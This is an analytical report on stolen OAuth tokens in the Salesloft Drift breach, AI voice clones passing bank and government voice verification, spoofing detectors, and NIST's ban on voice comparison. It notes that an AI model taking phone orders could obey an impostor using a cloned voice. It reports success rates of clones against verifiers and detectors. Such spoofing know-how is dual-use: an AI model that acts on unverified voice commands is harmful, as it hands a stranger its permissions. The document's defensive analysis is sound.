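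When a token is only a reference to a record that the issuer keeps, the service sends it to the issuer each time an application presents it, so the issuer can reject it as soon as it is revoked. This adds a query to every request and makes the service dependent on the issuer. If the issuer is unreachable, the service has to either refuse everybody or accept tokens it cannot check, some of which may be stolen.

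As a compromise, a service can also remember each answer for, say, one minute. A revoked token then works for at most a minute longer, and an outage of a few seconds goes mostly unnoticed. Saltzer warned about stored decisions of this kind in 1974, but here they expire.

### How long a stolen token works

Suppose an access token lasts one hour, the upper limit Jones and Hardt advise, and a thief copies it at a random moment during that hour. The time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to 60 minutes, so the average is 30 minutes. In general, a token with lifetime L has L/2 left on average and L at worst.

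Revocation shortens the thief's access only if it happens before the token expires and the service checks with the issuer that the token is still valid. If the issuer revokes the token ten minutes after the theft, the thief usually has access for the full ten minutes. In one case out of six, the token expires sooner, after five minutes on average, so the average access time is 10 − 5/6, or about 9 minutes.

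A stolen refresh token is much worse, because the thief can exchange it for new access tokens until somebody revokes it or it expires. The table is based on three assumptions: access tokens last one hour, the refresh token does not expire in the meantime, and an issuer that revokes a refresh token also cancels the access tokens that came from it. The twelve days run from the first known export at Drift, on 8 August, to the revocation on 20 August.

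| What the thief copied | How the service checks access tokens | Revocation after 10 minutes | Revocation after 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Locally | 30 minutes on average, 60 at most | The same |
| Access token | By asking the issuer | About 9 minutes on average, 10 at most | 30 minutes on average, 60 at most |
| Refresh token | Locally | 10 minutes, plus up to an hour | 12 days, plus up to an hour |
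| Refresh token | By asking the issuer | 10 minutes | 12 days |

The extra hour exists because the thief can fetch a new access token just before revocation, and a service that checks tokens locally will accept it until it expires.

Twelve days is 576 times the half hour that the thief would have had on average with a single access token. Shortening the lifetime of access tokens to five minutes would cut that half hour to two and a half minutes, but it would not shorten the twelve days. Larsen and colleagues recommend shorter session timeouts in Salesforce, which are sensible against a copied session but do not limit a thief who can renew the session at will.

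The revocation on 20 August came two days after the last export that Google dated. It prevented further theft but could not recover the data already taken. Even if everyone involved could have revoked the tokens within a second of deciding to, the thief would still have had at least ten days of access, because nobody had noticed the intrusion.

### A thief who can still read the store

Some authorization servers replace the refresh token every time an application uses it, and treat a second use of the old one as a sign of theft. This works well against a thief who copied the token store once, but a thief who can keep reading the store doesn't need to use the refresh token. Drift would go on fetching new access tokens for its own work, and the thief could copy each one as it arrived. If access tokens lasted only five minutes, the thief would have to copy them more often. Access would last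 for as long as the thief could read the store, plus the remaining lifetime of the last token copied.

Revoking every token does not end the risk if customers then reconnect to a system that may still be compromised. In its first notice about the incident, Salesloft said it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce, and asked administrators to log in and authorise Drift again. Each administrator who did so put a new token into Drift's store. For about a week, until Salesforce blocked Drift's connection on 27 August, customers who followed the instructions were giving new tokens to a system that investigators had not yet cleared. Salesloft did not take Drift offline until 5 September, and Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs to that day. Salesloft saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity, and no company has reported the theft of a new token, but Salesloft should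 have waited until Drift was cleared before asking customers to reconnect.

The safer order is to shut the intruder out, replace the application's own keys and only then let customers reconnect. An application that runs on a server normally has to send its own secret key with a refresh token, so a thief who has both can renew access from anywhere. Salesloft replaced all the keys it managed centrally and said this invalidated the affected tokens. It brought Drift back on 16 September and restored the outside connections gradually.

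Revocation on this scale also disrupts work for people who did nothing wrong. On 28 August Salesforce disconnected every Salesloft product as a precaution, although Salesloft saw no sign that any product other than Drift was compromised. Sales staff could no longer import records, and their activities stopped appearing in Salesforce. Salesforce restored the connections on 7 September, except for Drift's, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben. Because the two systems had been running separately, customers had to reconcile their records before they could synchronise again. The disruption was easy to justify after a proven theft, but a company that only suspects one may hesitate to revoke access, and any stolen tokens will keep working until it does.

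### The OAuth revocation standard

RFC 7009, a standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, gives applications a common way to cancel a token. The application sends the token to a dedicated address on the authorization server and identifies itself. The server checks that it issued the token to this application and invalidates it at once, though the change may take some time to reach all of the server's machines. If the token was already invalid, the server still reports success, because there is nothing left to cancel. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the application has to assume that the token still works and try again later.

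The standard requires servers to be able to revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends this for access tokens. When an application asks to revoke a refresh token, a server that can also revoke access tokens should cancel all those that came from the same approval. If the server can't revoke access tokens, they keep working until they expire, which is the extra hour in the table above.

The standard is meant for cancelling tokens that are no longer needed, such as when a user logs out or uninstalls an app. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that it is not intended as a countermeasure against token theft, and the Drift case shows why it would be a poor one. Only the application that received a token may request its revocation under the standard, and when the token was stolen from that application, the application's own systems may be compromised. Customers and issuers can also cancel tokens,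 but the standard leaves the method to each issuer.

A revocation request under the standard also reaches only one issuer. Drift had connections to Salesforce, Google Workspace, Slack and others, and a request to one of them changes nothing at the rest. The standard did not cover the API keys, and it does not specify how an issuer should inform services that check tokens locally. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention that the issuer and these services could exchange messages in the background, but no standard for such messages existed in 2013.

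### Telling other organisations

In September 2025, a few weeks after the Drift theft, the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, published three final specifications for sending security warnings between organisations. They are meant to fill a gap that arises when a service lets people log in through another company. The service receives confirmation that the login succeeded but no later updates, although the session may last for days or weeks (OpenID Foundation, 2025).

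The Shared Signals Framework covers delivery. One organisation acts as the transmitter and another as the receiver, and they agree in advance which kinds of event the transmitter will report. For each event, the transmitter sends a "security event token", which is a message in a standard format and, despite its name, doesn't give access to anything. The transmitter can push these messages to the receiver, or the receiver can collect them. The other two specifications define what the messages mean. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a session, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to the security of an account.

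If a company's device management system finds malware on an employee's laptop, the company's login service can send a "session revoked" event to every connected service that receives such events. SGNL (2024), which sells software for this purpose, explains that the event is meant to log users out of open sessions. A service that checks signed tokens locally could also use the event to keep a list of sessions whose unexpired tokens it should refuse.

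A signal of this kind might have led Google to revoke the Drift Email tokens sooner. Salesloft and Salesforce knew by 20 August that someone had stolen Drift's tokens, but Google revoked the mail tokens only after its own finding eight days later. Earlier revocation might not have protected any mail, though, because the only mail access that Google has dated took place on 9 August, before anyone could have sent a warning.

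The specifications also let each receiver decide how to respond to a message, and a service that has not set up a connection with the transmitter beforehand never receives it. The OpenID Foundation's examples concern a user's device, credentials or account. At Drift, the compromised party was an application acting for hundreds of companies, so the organisations would have needed to agree on how to report that and how much to shut down in response. Such a message would also need strong protection against forgery, because anyone able to forge it could disconnect hundreds of companies. It would not recall exported data or, by itself, stop work already under way.

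### Adoption by late 2026

*Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) names Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta and SailPoint as adopters of the specifications. Tulshibagwale has an interest in their adoption, as chief technology officer of SGNL and co-chair of the group that writes them. The list is weak evidence of how many of these companies' products send signals, and weaker evidence of how many act on them. Some services do not support the specifications, and SGNL sells custom links to them.

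Implementers first tested their products against the final specifications in October 2025. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports eight organisations, but its results list eight implementations from seven organisations, because SGNL entered two. Okta's product and one of SGNL's passed both as transmitter and as receiver. Salesforce was not on the list. The test showed that the products could exchange messages, which is much easier to arrange at a conference than across the hundreds of services a large company may use.

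Certification would let buyers check suppliers' claims, but it has moved slowly. In January, Tulshibagwale (2026) told the working group in *Certification launch prep* that its first goal for the year was to launch a programme for transmitters. In May, the OpenID Foundation's *Conformance Testing for OpenID Shared Signals Framework* still offered no tests for receivers, which matter most after a theft because they are the services that have to end the session.

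The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft report, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), with recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, one weakness identified in the draft is how organisations revoke tokens. The OpenID Foundation has since reported that NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA have released the report.

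The OpenID Foundation's separate CAEP Interoperability Profile would tell implementers what they must support to work with one another. It was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) records that the public review began on 27 July and that the working group decided on 15 September to revise the text and restart the review. The new reviews will take 15 and 60 days and will be followed by another two-week vote, so the profile cannot become final before the middle of December.

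## Cloned voices against bank and government phone lines

On many bank and government phone lines, customers log in by saying a short phrase, and software compares their voice with a stored sample. This check is called speaker verification. Since 2023, journalists and researchers have repeatedly got past it with AI-cloned voices.

In these cases, an impostor uses AI to clone a voice, and no AI agent fails. The cases still matter for agents because an agent that takes orders by phone has to know who is speaking. If the office assistant obeys anyone who sounds like the director, a stranger with a copy of her voice can use every permission the assistant has.

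Banks adopted voice authentication partly because their older security questions had stopped working. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, told KQED that people's Social Security numbers, addresses and phone numbers are now readily available.

### How speaker verification works

Until May 2026, Amazon's AWS ran Voice ID, a speaker verification service for call centres. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* sets out the steps for authenticating callers with it.

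To enrol a customer who is calling for the first time, a member of staff confirms their identity by an older method, such as asking for their mother's maiden name or texting them a code. The software then collects 30 seconds of speech, excluding silences, and computes a voiceprint, a list of numbers that reflects features such as pitch, rhythm and loudness. An impostor who gets past the maiden-name question enrols their own voice, and the system will later recognise the impostor as the customer.

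Voice ID worked with any words the caller said, but many other services use a fixed phrase. According to HSBC's *Voice ID*, customers enrol by saying "My voice is my password" up to five times.

On a later call, the caller first claims an identity, for example by entering a customer number. The software computes a new voiceprint, by default from ten seconds of speech in Amazon's service, and compares it with the one on file for that customer. A common measure of how alike they are is cosine similarity:

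s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u is the stored voiceprint and v the new one. The score is 1 if the two lists of numbers are in exactly the same proportions, and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Nobody says a phrase the same way twice, so even a genuine caller scores below 1.

The system therefore needs a threshold, and accepts any caller whose score reaches it. The organisation that runs the phone line chooses the threshold. AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration* describes the threshold as a setting from 0 to 100.

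Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejections. In an invented example, a bank using a threshold of 0.50 wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 and wrongly rejects one genuine call in 100. Raising the threshold to 0.60 might cut false accepts to one in 10,000 but increase false rejections to one in 20.

False rejections inconvenience genuine customers. In a case before the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-5921701*, HSBC blocked a customer's £400 payment to a friend in June 2025 and asked him to call. He repeated the phrase as instructed, and by his account an employee then told him he had failed voice verification. In another decision, *DRN 6253088*, the ombudsman accepted that voice recognition does not suit every Halifax customer and that some have to prove their identity another way. A bank with voice login therefore needs a second way to verify callers,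 which an impostor can also try to exploit, for instance by deceiving the person who answers.

### Tests on live phone lines

In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, recorded about five minutes of his own speech, used a free online service to clone his voice, and phoned Lloyds Bank to get into his account. The automated line asked for his date of birth and then for a passphrase, which he played in the cloned voice from his computer. Lloyds' system rejected the clone several times before accepting an adjusted version.

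A month later, a Guardian Australia journalist did the same to his own account at Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare payments service. Cyber Daily reports that four minutes of audio were enough for the clone, and that by then 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million Australian Taxation Office (ATO) customers had used voiceprints.

In 2024, the BBC's Shari Vahl tested Santander and Halifax with a clone of her voice that an expert had made from one of her radio interviews. She reports in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* that both banks accepted it. The clone worked first through studio speakers and then through an iPad at her kitchen table.

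| Service | What it required besides the voice | Attempts | What the caller reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds, 2023 | Date of birth | Several failures, then success | Balances, recent transactions and transfers |
| Centrelink, 2023 | Customer reference number | Not reported | A self-service account |
| Santander, 2024 | Vahl called from her registered phone | No failure reported | Past the identity check |
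| Halifax, 2024 | Vahl called from her registered phone | No failure reported | Past the identity check |

The entry for Centrelink follows the summary in AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*.

These tests prove that a cloned voice could pass, but not how often. All three journalists attacked their own accounts, using good recordings and other details they already had. None reported moving money. Cox points out that a date of birth is often easy to find. The registered phone is a more serious obstacle. Vahl thinks a criminal would have to steal it while it was unlocked, which she calls "not straightforward, but very possible".

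Voice synthesis has improved since then, and defences have changed too. Lloyds told Vice in 2023 that it was already deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, the current instructions for Centrelink callers, tells them that the system can detect impersonators and recordings. That claim was false in March 2023, and Services Australia gives no test results to support it now.

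### Why a low false accept rate says nothing about clones

When a vendor advertises a false accept rate of 0.01%, it means that if 10,000 strangers claim to be a customer and speak in their own voices, the system will accept about one of them. That rate doesn't apply to cloned voices, because they are made to sound like the customer. Measuring how often the system accepts clones requires testing it with clones.

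In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested cloned voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, 25 men and 25 women, against a voice verifier. They used 20 minutes of each person's speech to train three freely available synthesis systems, two that turn text into speech and one that converts one person's speech into another person's voice. Each system then produced 20 minutes of cloned speech per person. The researchers set the verifier's threshold for a false accept rate of 0.01% and counted how many clones it accepted.

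| Type of clone | Average similarity to the real speaker | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion | 0.558 | 43.1% |
| Text-to-speech, weaker system | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| Text-to-speech, stronger system | 0.679 | 82.7% |

The verifier accepted the strongest clones 8,270 times as often as its threshold allows for strangers.

A higher threshold would stop more clones but also reject more genuine customers. Hong and colleagues say that two recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. They do not state their threshold, but if each system's scores are spread evenly around their average, it must lie above 0.558, because fewer than half of the voice-conversion clones passed, and below 0.598, because more than half of the weaker text-to-speech clones did. Rejecting even half of the strongest clones would have required a threshold of about 0.68, well inside the range where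 genuine customers score.

The percentages do not transfer directly to any bank. The abstract says that clones easily bypass "commercial speaker verification systems", but the paper's verifier is ECAPA-TDNN, a research architecture that Hong and colleagues trained on a public collection of recordings. A commercial product may do better or worse. The paper also gives no false rejection rate for its threshold, so it is unclear whether the system would reject too many genuine customers for a bank to use it. Twenty minutes is also a lot of speech to have from one person. Cox and the Guardian Australia journalist managed with four or five minutes, although against different systems.

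### What repeated attempts do

If a caller passes with probability p on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A stranger has a 0.01% chance of getting in on one attempt and a 0.03% chance over three, and would need almost 7,000 attempts for an even chance. Three attempts raise a clone's chance of getting in from 43.1% to 81.6% for the weakest clones in Hong and colleagues' study, and from 82.7% to 99.5% for the strongest.

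Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate an impostor's chances. The 82.7% might mean that the clones of about 41 speakers always pass and those of the other nine never do, so trying the same clone again wouldn't help. But an impostor can change the clone between attempts, as Cox did after each round of failures at Lloyds, because he knew from the rejections that he had to.

A bank should limit the number of attempts, but a limit of three still gives even the weakest clones a good chance of getting through. With the invented false rejection rate of one in 20, a limit of one would turn away 5% of genuine callers, while three independent attempts would turn away only one in 8,000.

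### Spoofing detectors

The verifier only establishes whose voice the speech resembles, and cloned voices can score as high as those of real customers, so its score alone cannot separate the two. Vendors therefore add a spoofing detector, a classifier that checks for signs that speech is synthetic or a replayed recording.

Organisations do not always turn the detector on. In Amazon's service, it ran only if the call centre had enabled fraud detection as well as authentication. The detector also needed ten seconds of speech, while call centres could shorten the time required for authentication. A call centre that did so could have received the authentication result before the detector had checked whether the voice was real.

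Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo in Canada developed an attack on systems that have such detectors. According to the university's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, the attack beat some of the less sophisticated systems in up to 99% of cases within six attempts. Against Amazon's system, a single four-second attack succeeded 10% of the time, and the rate rose to over 40% in less than thirty seconds.

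Both results depend heavily on retries. If attempts are independent, a chance of about 54% on each gives a 99% chance of success within six. At 10% per attempt, five attempts give 41%, which matches the Amazon result, although the university does not say how many attempts fitted into the thirty seconds. "Up to 99 per cent" is therefore the right figure for a phone line that allows six attempts, though the chance on a single attempt is lower.

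Hong and colleagues tested a different weakness, that a detector has to learn from examples of synthetic speech. Their detector combined a model trained on 436,000 hours of multilingual speech with a spoofing classifier. They measured its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts the same share of fake speech as it rejects of real speech. The rate was 0.83% on new speakers with the three synthesis systems used in training, but rose to 24.84% on speech from eight systems not used in training.

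The unfamiliar set is small, with 157 real and 169 synthetic utterances. An equal error rate of 24.84% corresponds to 39 real utterances rejected and 42 synthetic ones accepted. With so few utterances, chance could move the result by about 6.5 percentage points in either direction, and an average of 21 utterances per synthesis system is too few to rank the systems. But even at the low end of that range, about 18%, the error rate would be more than twenty times the rate on familiar systems, so the decline is very unlikely to be due to chance.

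Other changes did less harm or were easier to correct for. When the researchers tested the detector on two English test sets from 2021 without retraining it, the equal error rate rose to only 3.48% and 4.59%. Audio compression made almost no difference. Background noise raised the error rate to 16.24%, but training with noisy examples brought it down to 2.55%.

Developers can prepare a detector for noise by adding noise to the training data, but they cannot train it on the output of a synthesis system that does not exist yet. Hong and colleagues say that new architectures appear every month and that retraining a detector takes months or years. The vendor Veridas had to block every spoof to pass a standard test, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. A pass only covers the kinds of spoof that the testers tried.

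### Verifier and detector together

An impostor has to pass both the detector and the verifier on the same call, so *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) recommends assessing them in tandem. Hong and colleagues report results for the two separately, so readers have to calculate the combined rate.

Imagine a clone that is as convincing as the strongest in the study and comes from a system as unfamiliar to the detector as the eight new ones. The verifier accepts it 82.7% of the time and the detector passes it 24.84% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the chance of passing both is

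0.827 × 0.2484 ≈ 0.205,

or about 20%. For a clone from a familiar system, the same calculation gives 0.7%.

The two checks' errors may well be related, because a very natural clone may be both closer to the customer's voice and harder to recognise as synthetic. In the worst case for the bank, every clone that gets past the detector also gets past the verifier, and 24.8% get through. In the best case, the two checks never stop the same clone, so the verifier stops 17.3%, the detector stops another 75.2%, and 7.5% get through.

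The detector cuts the success rate of the strongest clones from more than 80% to between about 8% and 25%. But at 20% per call, an impostor who makes three independent calls has about a 50% chance of getting through at least once.

At the threshold that produces an equal error rate of 24.84%, the detector also rejects about a quarter of genuine speech, which no bank would accept. Relaxing the threshold to let more customers in would let more clones through too. Researchers find the equal error threshold after the test, when they already know which utterances were fake, but a bank has to set its threshold in advance, without knowing which synthesis system the next impostor will use. In practice, a detector facing unfamiliar clones might reject few customers but miss far more than a quarter of the fakes.

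### The banks' case for voice login

Lloyds, Halifax and Santander told the journalists in similar replies that voice login is more secure than "traditional knowledge-based authentication methods" and is one of several layers of protection.

It is fair to compare voice login with knowledge-based questions. A thief who buys a leaked list of 10,000 customers' birth dates can get into nearly all their accounts if the bank asks only for a date of birth. If the bank also checks the voice, with a false accept rate of 0.01%, a thief using their own voice gets into about one. To do better with clones, the thief has to find a recording of each customer and match it to the right account. This takes work, so the voice check protects people with no public recordings much better than it protects politicians or radio presenters. Cox, whose own test had just succeeded, still thought that most consumers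 were probably better off with voice login, given how rare this kind of fraud was in 2023.

In *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025), the US Social Security Administration says that about 40% of direct deposit fraud involves someone phoning to change a beneficiary's bank details, and that identifying questions are no longer enough to prevent it. The agency required people to use two-factor authentication online or visit an office; it did not adopt voice login. Voice login can be better than asking for birth dates but still worse than other methods a bank could use.

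The little evidence about actual fraud comes from the banks. Lloyds said that voice login had significantly reduced phone banking fraud, and HSBC UK (2021) claimed that its system had protected almost £249 million of customers' money in a year, though that was before voice cloning became cheap. Santander said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice login, and Lloyds knew of no case in which a synthetic voice had been used against a customer. These statements deserve some weight, because frequent fraud would produce many complaints, but they cannot rule out rare cases. When a cloned voice passes the check, the bank's records show a verified customer, so the bank may never discover how the thief got in.

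The claim about layers is harder to assess, because voice login often replaces a layer. FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever* describes how the bank recognises the customer's phone number and voice, and no longer asks for a personal ID or security number. Centrelink tells callers that they don't need a PIN or answers to security questions if they have a voiceprint. Santander's remaining layer is the phone, which is reasonable, but Centrelink's is a customer number, which works more like a username than a secret.

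Layers also help when riskier requests need stronger proof. Santander told Vahl that its checks depend on what the customer asks for, so a cloned voice might be enough to hear a balance but not to send money to a new account. This is a good design, and an agent that answers the phone needs it too. The agent should treat a passed voice check as weak evidence, enough only for minor requests, and ask for another form of proof before it changes an address or opens the records room.

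Even minor requests can do damage, though, because a thief who obtains only a list of recent payments can use it to deceive the customer directly. Vahl had recently spoken to a woman who believed a criminal who claimed to be calling from her bank, because he knew about her transactions.

### Voice login in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that it was "crazy" for financial institutions still to accept voiceprints. "AI has fully defeated that," he said (Fortune, 2025). He was close to right about callers who can try again with a better clone, but he overstated the threat from a single attempt, because the weakest clones in Hong and colleagues' study failed more often than they passed. NIST has since prohibited voice comparison under its guidelines for US federal agencies.

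The large suppliers have been leaving the market. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Voice ID on 20 May 2025 and ended the service a year later. Google removed its equivalent, Speaker ID, from its website in July 2025, according to *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025). Microsoft bought Nuance, which then had 80 to 90 percent of the market, in 2022. Matt Smallman, a consultant whom Mitchell interviewed, said that Microsoft was still making small improvements to Nuance's product but had let relationships with major clients fade.

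The reasons for this were largely commercial. Smallman describes Amazon's and Google's products as cheap and "good enough", without the synthetic speech detection that the largest banks need. He adds that the danger to the two companies' reputations grew as clones became harder to detect. Simon Marchand, another consultant, told Biometric Update that Amazon had invested too little in a technology it did not understand. Amazon recommended that its customers move to Pindrop, which also sells voice authentication, and let them take their voiceprints with them.

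Most organisations that use voice login have kept it. In 2026 Lloyds Bank, Halifax and HSBC were still inviting customers to enrol in voice login, which Lloyds and Halifax call *Voice ID*. Centrelink also still offers voiceprints, so three of the four services that the journalists fooled have kept them. Among the new adopters, Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts announced in 2025 that it would let its nearly 200,000 members reach their accounts with just their voice.

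The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) has also kept its system. Under the ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026), customers may delete a voiceprint and enrol a new one if their voice has changed. This does not revoke access the way Salesforce could with Drift's tokens, by cancelling them and replacing them with different ones. The new voiceprint comes from the same voice, so a clone that matched the old one will probably match the new one. A customer whose voice a criminal has copied would have to give up voice login and go back to answering a series of questions on every call.

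## The NIST rule against voice comparison, and what replaces it

NIST's guideline on how people should log in to US government systems bans voice comparison in one sentence: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used" (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Identity Guidelines*).

### What the rule covers

NIST wrote the guideline under a federal law that makes it responsible for minimum security requirements for federal information systems. The guideline covers people who log in to those systems over a network, but national security systems are normally exempt. In a comment on a draft companion volume, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the American Civil Liberties Union (EPIC and ACLU, 2023) called the guidelines voluntary but said state agencies also consult them. An agency that uses voice login cannot claim to follow the guideline, whether or not it is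 required to.

The guideline does not cover entry to buildings. Private companies may adopt it or ignore it, so Lloyds and HSBC can keep their voice logins. It may still affect private companies indirectly. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, now offers assessments against the new text, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. A provider that wants this certificate will presumably have to give up voice comparison.

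Temoshok and colleagues define biometrics as the automated recognition of people by biological or behavioural characteristics, including voice patterns. The rule therefore does not cover a clerk who recognises a colleague's voice on the phone, although a good voice clone might fool her too. It also does not cover software that only turns speech into text, because such software does not identify the speaker.

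### Why NIST limits all biometrics

Temoshok and colleagues give five reasons for limiting all biometrics, and each applies to voices, but they don't separately explain the ban on voice comparison.

Most importantly, the false match rate, NIST's term for the false accept rate, does not account for active impersonation. The guideline requires a rate of one in 10,000 or better, but at one in 10,000, Hong and colleagues' verifier still accepted most text-to-speech clones.

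Biometric comparison is also probabilistic, whereas a password is either right or wrong. Biometric traits aren't secret, since anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass. A voice is at least as easy to capture, as Vahl's radio interviews showed. Storing biometric data centrally also raises privacy concerns.

The remaining reason is that biometrics are hard to revoke. Template protection is a partial remedy, in which the service stores a scrambled version of the measurements. If a thief steals the database, the service can change the scrambling so the stolen copy no longer matches anything. NIST considers this comparable to replacing a password but says that few such products are available. *Comments on the Recommended Use of Biometrics* (2017), by the research company Pomcor, made a similar point about the previous edition. It argued that revocable methods for faces and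 voices lagged behind the best ordinary ones, so requiring revocable methods would keep agencies from using the state of the art.

Even if template protection were widely available, it would solve only part of the problem for voices. It helps against a thief who copies the stored voiceprint, but a thief with a clone of the voice doesn't need the voiceprint. The service scrambles the measurements of the cloned voice in the same way as the stored ones, so the two match as well as they would without the protection.

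### Why a biometric needs a device

NIST allows the remaining biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, a device that holds a secret and can prove that it does. Typically, a phone stores a secret key and the owner's fingerprint unlocks it, so an attacker needs both that phone and a copy of the fingerprint. NIST recommends comparing the fingerprint on the device because a central system is more open to large-scale attacks. Agencies must also offer every user a non-biometric alternative.

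This requirement alone would rule out many voice logins. Centrelink asks for a customer number and a voice, but uses no device that proves the caller's identity. Santander recognises the customer's registered phone number, which is closer to meeting the requirement, but a phone number is not a secret stored in the phone. When a central server does the comparison, NIST also requires the agency to authenticate the microphone or the device containing it, and to protect the connection. An ordinary phone call would probably fail both tests. The ban therefore matters most for systems that could otherwise meet NIST's requirements, such as an app that unlocks a key when it recognises its owner's voice.

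### From the drafts to the final text

The first public draft, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2022), and the second, *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2024), treated voice like any other biometric and did not include the ban on voice comparison.

| Provision | December 2022 draft | August 2024 draft | July 2025 final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice comparison | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Prohibited |
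| Spoof detection | Recommended | Recommended | Required for faces, recommended for irises and fingerprints |
| Recommended limit on successful spoofs | 10% for each type of attack | Below 15% | Below 7% |
| Revocable templates for central comparison | Required | Not required | Not required |

NIST added the ban at some point in the nine months between the second draft and 30 May 2025, when its editorial review board approved the final text. The change log lists the ban but gives no reason for it. NIST also loosened some limits during drafting, dropping the revocation requirement after the first draft and relaxing the limit on spoofs before tightening it.

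EPIC and the ACLU made the clearest request for a rule on voices in April 2023, when they asked NIST to advise agencies against using voiceprints. They cited the journalists' tests at Lloyds and Centrelink, and a 2021 study in which deepfake faces passed recognition systems 85 to 95 percent of the time. They also noted that the US immigration service was already using voiceprints for migrants' regular check-ins. They thought it was bad policy to keep adding countermeasures against fakes in biometric checks, because each one also keeps out some people entitled to the service. They preferred biometric checks on a person's own device, with in-person or live help as an alternative. NIST's next draft, sixteen months later, still allowed voice comparison, so it is unclear how much their comment contributed to the ban.

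Other commenters wanted looser limits. Campbell Cowie of iProov, which sells face verification, argued in 2024 that two biometrics should count as two separate factors if a breach of one would leave the other secure. He pointed out that a criminal can get both the device and the PIN by stealing a phone and threatening its owner. But the criminal can also force the owner to look into a camera. Two biometrics are also less independent than they seem, since a single video can supply both a face and a voice to copy.

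A commenter on the first draft made a better case for central biometrics, arguing that people lend each other tokens and PINs, and can enrol a friend's fingerprint on their own device. On this view, a biometric need not be secret as long as the measurement is genuine. That may hold for a fingerprint reader with a guard beside it, but on a phone line the service cannot control what produces the sound, so it cannot be sure the measurement is genuine. In any case, NIST does not claim that its requirements stop people from sharing credentials willingly.

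### Signing a fresh challenge

The strongest replacement is a device that proves it holds a secret key without revealing the key. NIST's guideline has three levels of assurance and does not require this at all of them. At the middle level, agencies must offer a login method that resists phishing (luring someone to a fake service to collect their login details). At the highest level, every login must use such a method.

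Suppose the director registers her phone with her bank's website. The phone creates two linked keys for that site. The private key stays on the phone, and the bank stores the public key, which can verify signatures but cannot make them. When she logs in later, five things happen:

1. Her browser opens an encrypted connection and verifies the site's name.
2. The bank sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once. In the second draft, Temoshok and colleagues required at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion values.
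3. The phone looks up the key for that site's name and asks her to unlock it with a PIN or fingerprint.
4. The phone signs the challenge together with the site's name.
5. The bank verifies the signature with the public key and checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent.

In symbols, the phone computes

σ = Sign(k, c ‖ n),

where k is the private key, c the challenge, n the site's name as the browser verified it, and ‖ means that the two are joined together. A recording of yesterday's login is useless, because today's c is different. If a fraudulent email leads her to a copy of the site, the name n is different too. The phone finds no key for that name, so it has nothing to send. WebAuthn, a common standard for such logins, selects the key by site name in this way. The director is protected even if she never notices that the site is fake, and this is what NIST means by phishing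 resistance.

A key is also easy to revoke. If she loses the phone, the bank deletes the public key, and her new phone creates a new key pair. But the signature protects only the login. Afterwards the bank usually issues a session token, and a thief who copies it may be able to use it, as the thief did with Drift's tokens.

### Passphrases and codes read aloud

A spoken passphrase is the same on every call. A bank could defeat a simple recording by asking the caller to repeat random words instead. But a text-to-speech clone of the customer's voice can say any words the bank chooses, because repeating them doesn't require a secret that only the customer has.

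A one-time code depends on a secret and works only once, but NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* states that such codes are not phishing-resistant. For example, a thief calls the director, claims to be from her bank, and starts a login at the real bank during the call. The bank texts her a code, she reads it aloud, and the thief types it in. The code is genuine and unused, and NIST allows codes sent this way to remain valid for up to ten minutes. The bank cannot tell from the code whose login she meant to approve.

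| | Spoken passphrase with voice comparison | One-time code read aloud | Signed challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the service receives | The speech resembles the customer's | The caller knows a code sent to her phone | The registered device holds the private key |
| Copying an earlier login | Can succeed | Fails | Fails |
| Passing the response through an impostor | Can succeed | Can succeed while the code is valid | Fails, because the site's name is wrong |
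| Replacement after theft | Impossible, since the voice stays the same | The service sends a new code | The service deletes the public key and registers another |

### Confirming spoken orders to an AI assistant

NIST wrote its guideline for people logging in, so applying it to an AI assistant that takes orders by phone is an inference. The ban covers only the use of the voice to establish identity, so users can still make requests by speaking. Proof of identity has to come from another source, and the best one is a separate device that displays the exact action requested.

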